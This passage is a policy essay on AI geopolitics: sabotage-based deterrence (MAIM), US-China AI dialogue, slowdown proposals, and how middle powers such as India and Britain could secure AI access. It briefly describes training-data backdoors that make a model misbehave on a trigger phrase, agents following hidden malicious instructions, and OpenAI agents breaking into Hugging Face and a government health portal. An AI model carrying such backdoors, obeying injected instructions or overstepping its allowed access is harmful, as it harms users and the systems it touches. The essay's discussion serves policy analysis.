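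This reasoning assumes that nuclear deterrence would survive a large AI lead, and that governments believe it would. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that leaders act on what they expect a technology to do. A president who wrongly thought his missiles were about to become useless might still attack.

A government that rules out war can still try something less drastic, such as sabotage. Suppose China could keep its expected share at 50 instead of 10 by secretly wrecking an American training run. If a nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000 on the same scale, the gain of 40 would justify the sabotage as long as the chance of causing such a war was below 4%. Nuclear weapons may therefore make rivals more likely to turn to covert attacks.

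### The threat to sabotage superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

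One argument is that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of restraint, so they would try to stop the project before it succeeded. Spies could follow its progress, hackers could corrupt the training of its models, and as a last resort missiles could destroy its data centres. On this view, a government that expected such a response would not try to gain sole control in the first place.

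Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare the threat behind AI deterrence to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, which aim to prevent a capability from appearing rather than to retaliate. They think the clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. A lead of a few months could then become an enormous gap in capability.

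Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make the threat predictable. Each would explain which projects it considered intolerable and how its response would escalate from minor disruption. Governments would also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation to seek a decisive lead.

### Would the threat work?

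A rival first has to recognise when to act. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which looks like a reason to attack. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, but people still supervised it. The definition of a recursion doesn't specify whether a foreign government should start sabotage when AI leads 60%, 90% or 100% of the research.

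AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies would probably count chips and data centres, although a new algorithm might matter more. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. A government could miss a breakthrough, or mistake a large cloud computing project for an attempt to build superintelligence and attack it.

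False alarms could easily outnumber correct warnings. Suppose a rival makes a bid for a decisive lead in one year out of 20. An intelligence agency detects 90% of these bids but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Over 200 years, it would detect nine of the ten bids and raise 19 false alarms, so about two thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to check. They also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a country can easily avoid attacking an American power grid, whereas AI companies want to automate their research and may approach a vague limit on that work without meaning to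 challenge anyone. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still could not determine how much faster progress had become, and a foreign spy would probably know less.

The rival also has to be able to do enough damage. Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to find ways to spread training across many sites or hide it underground, and note that a country can rebuild what it loses. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, that most AI companies have poor security, and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja have the better argument for now, at least about causing a delay. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Even a six-month delay would matter a lot if the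 leader were only six months ahead. But the United States would then have the same reason to sabotage China's projects.

A threat might also fail because the leader does not believe it. A 2018 American policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, but Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Many people would also see bombing a data centre as an outrage and training a model as ordinary business. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that attitude to change as governments understand the stakes. Quiet, deniable sabotage seems much more believable than a missile strike.

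Even a believable threat might not persuade the leader to stop. Researchers at RAND point out that sabotage could do no worse to the leader than end its programme, which it would also lose by giving in. If it carries on, the attack may fail or never come. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still push the leader towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. The push towards less dangerous methods depends on the rival tolerating everything except a recursion, because the leader would then lose only part of its programme by complying but might lose all of it by refusing.

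The most serious objection is that the threat could cause the war it is meant to prevent. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each government rushes to attack first because it expects the other to attack as soon as superintelligence looks close. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race, and that without agreed rules a country like Russia might choose open war once it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models. They are right that the danger would exist without their proposal. But the agreed rules are the part most likely to make the threat safer, and they require governments to cooperate while preparing to sabotage each other.

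Other researchers would rather reduce what rivals could gain from an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry resilient enough to survive one. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which relies on data centres remaining vulnerable. Protecting data centres makes them harder to sabotage, but China might take this as a sign that the United States was preparing to pull ahead.

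### Countries that could only watch

Most middle powers could not make such a threat. Few have the spies to follow a secret project or the weapons to stop it, and most have no nuclear weapons to deter the leader from retaliating. Britain has skilled government hackers, but attacking an American data centre would endanger its alliance with the United States, which maintains its nuclear missiles. India would risk losing its largest export market. A middle power that feared the leader would mostly have to hope that China or Russia acted, with no say in when or how.

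A country that took no part in a conflict between the leader and its rivals could still be harmed by it. An American company's data centre in Norway or the United Arab Emirates might become a target, even though the host government had no control over the research inside it. A strike that cut off the AI British insurers and hospitals relied on would do the same damage as an American ban, even though the US government had not meant to harm Britain. Fighting around Taiwan would stop most of the world's supply of advanced chips, including those for Indian and European data centres.

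Cyberweapons can also spread beyond their targets. In 2017 Russian hackers attacked Ukraine with malicious software called NotPetya. It disabled computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk, which estimated its losses at up to $300 million. Denmark was not involved in the conflict and had no way to prevent the attack.

### Washington and Beijing

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and in it President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He does not want to share the American lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Such statements give China reason to expect few concessions later.

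The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in late September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It would cover both risks and benefits (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

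The governments also agreed to set up a separate channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to the Greek technology publication InfoCom, the White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gave the example of an AI system that accidentally launches a cyberattack and shuts down a hospital.

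Progress since then has been modest. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue was established but the two countries were still setting up the warning channel. He also said he expects them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. His remarks do not show whether the meeting due by November took place.

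A warning channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate unless American officials quickly explained what had happened. But the channel doesn't address the commitment problem, because explaining an accident doesn't limit how far ahead either country can get.

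Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that current relations between the United States and China allow. He argues that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. A much larger American lead might not make cooperation easier, since China would then have more to fear and the United States would have less reason to compromise.

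### What a slowdown would do

Some of the companies in the race want to slow it down. In September 2026, Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers coordinate the speed of progress, let outside evaluators work inside their companies and seek cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

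If American companies stopped improving their models for six months and Chinese companies continued at full speed, a six-month lead would disappear. But Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models. If they progressed at half speed because they had nothing new to copy, the United States would still be about three months ahead. The true figure is uncertain because nobody knows how much they would slow down.

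A slowdown could also make war less attractive to a rival. In the example with the prize of 100, suppose slower progress raised the rival's chance of winning later from 10% to 30%. With a war cost of 15, the leader might then concede up to 45, which is more than the 35 the rival could expect from fighting now. That would make a peaceful deal possible, though the leader would still have to be willing to offer enough.

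Slowing down only works if the rival can see it. A company could stop releasing models but keep improving them internally, which would hide its lead without reducing it. Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the Chinese government would have less evidence of how large the lead was. Outside evaluators could help, but Beijing might not trust evaluators chosen by an American company, especially if the company could redact their findings.

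Experts disagree about whether slower progress is safer. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when governments can't tell how close their rivals are, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that the danger is the race's speed, which encourages companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument is weaker if companies keep their best systems secret, as they do now. A slowdown would address both concerns if it let rivals check each other's progress, but it could be worse than no slowdown if it only prolonged the uncertainty.

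A voluntary slowdown by American companies would also be hard to make credible, because they could resume at any time and would be under pressure to do so if Chinese models caught up. Knowing this, the Chinese government would have little reason to restrain its own companies in return. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that governments could eventually verify where AI chips are and inspect each other's data centres with the help of AI. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described falls well short of that.

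## What can other countries do?

In June 2026 a single American order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) argued that customers would see the danger of depending on American models for anything essential, and would need a backup. The table compares six ways for a country to protect itself.

| Option | Main cost | When it has to start | If the leader reaches superintelligence |
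|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain with scarce supplies | Little, for a country that already has them | Before the leader can replace them | Works until the leader can make its own |
| Host data centres in return for access | Land, electricity and grid connections | One to two years before the country needs access | Works while the leader needs computing power abroad |
| Run open-weight models | Chips, and people to run them | Before developers stop publishing models | Keeps services going with much weaker AI |
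| Build a frontier model with other countries | About $500 billion | At least two years before the leader gets there | Works only if the model is ready in time |
| Join a bloc | Some freedom to deal with the rival bloc | At any time | Depends on the leader's goodwill |
| Agree to limit or ban superintelligence | Benefits of AI that everyone gives up | Before any country gets there | Too late |

### Supplies the leader needs

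American AI companies depend on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chips and South Korean memory. A Dutch embargo would work slowly, because the machines that ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, has already delivered would keep running until they needed spare parts. The embargo would also have to cover TSMC in Taiwan, which uses those machines. ASML also depends on the United States, since its subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its most advanced machines. So far the American government has gained more from ASML's position than the Dutch government has, by persuading the Netherlands to restrict the company's sales to China.

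Taiwan and South Korea could delay American data centres within months by stopping shipments. But both rely on American protection, Taiwan against China and South Korea against North Korea, so they could risk such a threat only if they were already about to lose that protection.

AI could also help the leading country replace foreign suppliers. Suppose, as an invented example, that the United States would need ten years to make its own version of ASML's machines, with six for research and design and four for building factories and testing parts. If AI made the research and design ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the job would take 4.6 years. If robots also halved the time for building and testing, it would take 2.6 years. In both cases, most of the remaining time is physical work, which would soon become the supplier's main protection. An open threat to withhold the machines would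 also shorten the supplier's advantage, because the United States would start looking for a replacement at once.

Leicht accepts that no such position is permanent, but values the income and bargaining power it gives a country while it works out what to do next. He also thinks countries should consider how inventions get produced. A medicine designed by AI still has to be made in a plant, so India's biotech industry could become more valuable, as could factories in Germany, Italy and Japan. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he urged governments to screen foreign takeovers of such firms. A country that sells a robotics factory for a few billion dollars today might be selling its main stake in the later economy.

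Minerals are harder to replace because intelligence can't create ore, but refining currently matters more than mining. According to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*, China does about 60% of the world's rare earth mining, 90% of the processing and 94% of the manufacturing of permanent magnets, which robots need for their motors. The United States could build its own refineries, and AI might find new deposits or equally good substitutes.

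Data is the weakest of these bargaining tools. A hospital system could charge a lot for patient records that exist nowhere else, but once an AI company has trained a model on them, the company no longer needs the seller. To keep its bargaining power, the seller would have to hold the records on its own computers and charge for each use.

### Trading electricity for access

American AI companies want more data centres than they can quickly build at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled what makes a site attractive and found that getting electricity quickly matters more than its price or the local tax rate. It estimates that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. At that rate, a country that could connect a one-gigawatt data centre one year sooner than its competitors would save the company more than $5 billion.

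Leicht wants countries to ask for equal access in return, so that any model sold in the United States would also be sold to them. He advises them to make these deals with companies rather than with the American government, which might break its promises in a dispute over tariffs. A company with billions invested in Norway would then have a reason to lobby for Norway in Washington.

Anthropic couldn't have kept such a promise in June, however, because its government had forbidden it to. Contracts usually excuse a supplier that has to obey an export ban. Leicht thinks the United States would hesitate to break a deal if that meant losing computing power its companies had already paid for. That hesitation protects a host country only if it is willing to switch the data centre off, and if it did, the company would stop investing there. The threat to switch it off would also lose its force once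 the leader had enough computing power at home.

Still, hosting chips leaves a country better off than a promise alone would, because the chips are on its territory. A government with the legal right to take over some of them in an emergency could run other models on them. It should negotiate that right before it grants planning permission, when the company most wants the site.

Countries can also buy shares in American AI developers, as government investment funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore already have. Shares bring in profits but no right to use the models, and a small investor can't change what the company does. The American government could also freeze the shares in a serious dispute, as it and its allies did with about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Shares therefore protect a country against the economic effects of an American lead much better if it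 stays on good terms with Washington.

### Relying on Chinese open models

Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* describes two main ways for a middle power to get advanced AI, renting closed American systems or building on the best open ones, and finds risks in both. The open systems are cheaper and available today, but they are mostly Chinese.

A hospital in Kerala that runs a Chinese model on its own computers sends no patient data to China, and China can't switch the model off. If the hospital uses the developer's online service instead, it loses both protections. Government bans on Chinese AI apps on official phones address the risks of the online services, and a downloaded model needs different precautions.

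The main worry about a downloaded model is that it might behave badly in untested situations. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that adding 250 specially written documents to a model's training data was enough to make it produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number of documents required hardly changed with the size of the model. A developer or a saboteur could use the same method to make a model write unsafe code for one customer. Nobody has shown that a Chinese company has done this, but a model's parameters are billions of numbers, and no known way of inspecting them can rule it out.

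Ordinary weaknesses are better documented. In 2025, CAISI, an American government body, found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. The American government has an interest in that finding, but users can check it. A country can reduce the risk by limiting what a model may do and having a second model from another developer check its work.

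A country can keep using a model it has downloaded, but the model will fall behind newer ones, and Chinese companies may stop releasing new open models. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht advises countries to combine weaker models of their own with deals to import AI from several suppliers. A government could then use the best American system for drug research and keep an older open model ready to run the benefits office if the American system became unavailable.

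If the leading country reached superintelligence and kept it secret, other countries would have nothing to copy. Open models would keep a government's benefits office running, but they wouldn't protect the office's computers from a much more capable attacker.

### Building a frontier model together

In January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for middle powers to cooperate against economic coercion (Bildt, *No more superpowers*). The most ambitious form of cooperation would be to build their own frontier model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that no mid-sized economy can build one alone. By its figures, the United States has about 14 times as much AI computing power as the other six rich democracies in the G7 combined.

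In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) expects such a project to take four years and need about three million of Nvidia's advanced chips and five to six gigawatts of power.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to win over voters and affected industries | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented computing power for the first months | $25 billion |
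| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help with the research | $3 billion |

Leicht stresses that these are rough guesses. The average of $125 billion a year would be about 0.5% of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia, the members he thinks most likely to join. By comparison, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* projects that five American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026. The project could spend less because it wouldn't have to serve hundreds of millions of customers while still doing research.

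Existing projects are much smaller. The EU has planned up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which together would have at most about a sixth of Leicht's number. ASML bought a large stake in the French developer Mistral in 2025, and South Korea's government has been funding a contest among domestic companies to build a national model. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions a new package of laws on technological sovereignty, including a second Chips Act. Brookings doubts that scattered projects worth a few billion dollars each can change much, and recommends concentrating on critical and regulated uses where control matters more than cost.

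Members of a joint project would have to agree on who controls the model. If Poland wanted to use it to guide drones and Ireland objected, a unanimity rule would let Ireland block the plan. Under majority voting, Ireland might end up helping to pay for a weapon it opposed. Members would also have to decide where to keep the model. Keeping a copy in every capital would stop the host country from shutting the others out, but it would give spies more places to steal it from.

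Leicht would let the project's scientists run it like a private company, with a senior official from each member government as the link to that government. Countries outside the core group could pay for guaranteed access but would not get a vote. To stop the United States from buying off one member with data centres and exemptions from export controls, he wants members to pay most of their contributions at the start and lose their shares if they leave.

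The project would also need American chips, and the American government could block their sale. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold lithography machines, and memory too if South Korea joined, unless the sales continued. He thinks this could work because the coalition would be asking for so little and because Nvidia, which wants more customers, would argue its case in Washington. But the countries with the most control over supplies the United States needs are the least likely to join. He doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would risk their relations with the United States.

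His timetable looks optimistic. He expects a frontier model about two years after the launch, but notes that Meta and xAI have struggled to keep up despite having money, chips and experience. He compares the project's ownership to that of Airbus, the European aircraft maker, which took about three decades to match Boeing. The project would also have to hire researchers from American companies before those companies handed most of the research to AI. On the podcast High Variance, Leicht discussed why middle powers may have only a few years to act.

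Leicht doesn't expect governments to pay for it. He also rejects a cheaper version, in which countries aim to stay a few months behind, because it would be unnecessary if American models were freely available and too weak if they weren't. In a reply, *The Future's Not Set*, guywj warns that such reasoning can become a case for doing nothing. That criticism is fair, because a weaker model would still be useful in the years when access is unreliable but being six months behind makes little difference to most work. In an earlier essay, *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) advised middle powers to compete instead at using frontier AI well.

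### Two blocs

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for AI. Britain was one of the first seven signatories (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026), and India signed on 20 February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security*, 2026). *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) reports 24 members by late June, including the EU, while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean also records complaints that the pact isn't binding and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

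Pax Silica aims to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Britain and India had signed before the June order, but their citizens lost access to Anthropic's models along with everyone else. Later that month 35 governments signed a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's foreign ministry has published. They wrote that they "intend to work together" to expand access to computing power and develop both open and closed models, but none of them promised to supply anything.

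On 15 November India, Britain, the United States and seven other members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure from hostile control and to set up working groups, including one on the use of AI in important industries. They also recognised the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but the declaration doesn't guarantee access to any model, so members shouldn't rely on it to keep hospitals and other essential services running. They might still gain investment and a US government more willing to listen to them.

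In June, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The scheme would help Britain and Canada more than India, which isn't in the G7.

China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July. China's official announcement, Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan among the signatories. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds Brazil, Serbia and others, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian members. Neither article lists Britain or India.

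The organisation's stated aims are international cooperation and AI that is safe, fair and useful to everyone. Xi Jinping has promised to help developing countries build their own AI capacity, DW reports. For a country that can't afford American services, free Chinese models and training may be more useful than a place in an American supply chain. But the aims don't include a right to future models, so members would depend on China's goodwill, as Pax Silica's members depend on America's.

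Countries don't yet have to choose. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups.

### An agreement to stop

The remaining option is to prevent any country from getting superintelligence alone. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium, MAGIC, that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits. This would remove the danger of a single leading country, but governments would argue over who controls the consortium, as they would in Leicht's project, with much more at stake.

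Others want nobody to build superintelligence for now. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on it until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the statement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another American nonprofit, then drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, several hundred times less than the largest runs of 2025, and require owners of more than 16 top AI chips to keep them where inspectors could monitor them.

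These proposals depend on the two countries with the most to lose. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues suggest that middle powers start without them. Members would ban superintelligence development at home and restrict trade with countries that refused to join. As the group grew, countries outside it would lose more trade, until even a superpower might prefer to sign. But the early members would suffer first. The United States buys about a fifth of the EU's goods exports, and it could also offer any wavering government a better deal.

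Inspectors would find large data centres fairly easily, because these use a lot of power and only a few companies make the chips. Those companies could refuse to sell chips to anyone who wouldn't register them. Secret sites would be harder to find. Iraq had accepted nuclear inspections in the 1980s, but inspectors learned the extent of its secret weapons programme only after the 1991 war.

Better training methods would also weaken any limit on computing power. If a dangerous model needs 1,000 times the permitted amount today, and researchers cut the requirement to a third every year, someone could train the model legally within about six and a half years. The institute's draft therefore bans research into better methods, but a few people can do this research with very little equipment, and governments would find it very hard to prove that nobody was doing it.

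Leicht considers a ban on superintelligence too vague to enforce and would rather ban AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. He expects the United States to refuse a general slowdown because it would give up more than China would. Chatham House thinks that global rules on AI can't work without the United States, but that middle powers could use United Nations talks to build cooperation among themselves. They could at least agree on how to test models and track chips, so that a treaty would be ready if a serious accident changed minds in Washington and Beijing.

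### What suits India and Britain

India should avoid committing itself to either side. American companies want to sell to its huge market, so it can ask them for low prices and equal access. It can also host large data centres. Google is already building one in Visakhapatnam, and the government could grant future permits only to data centres that reserve a share of their computing power for Indian users. Indian firms and public services can also run open models on local chips at a price the country can afford.

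These measures would not replace India's income from IT services. Its best chance of continuing to sell to the leading country may be to make physical goods. India already produces about a fifth of the world's generic medicines by volume, and if AI discovered many new drugs, someone would have to manufacture them. India should leave building a $500 billion AI model to richer countries, but it might later pay for guaranteed access to one. It also has a strong interest in an agreement that slows full automation, because so many of its people have only their labour to sell.

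Britain has fewer people, less industry and long waits for grid connections, so it can't offer American companies as much space or power. But it has skilled researchers, detailed health records and an AI Security Institute whose tests the companies value. It should use these to seek a written right of access to new models, first for the institute and for defending essential services. Britain's military ties to the United States make this approach more promising than it would be for India, but they also make a quarrel much more dangerous.

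Britain should also keep open models and enough of its own chips to run hospitals, payments and benefits through a long interruption. That would cost far less than a frontier model and would be useful whatever happened in Washington. Joining Leicht's project now would risk Britain's access to American AI for a model that might never work. If the United States cut Britain off again for months, the risk would be worth taking, and British researchers would be among the most useful contributions any country could make to the project. The government could prepare by working out with Canada and the EU how they would share the project's costs and control.
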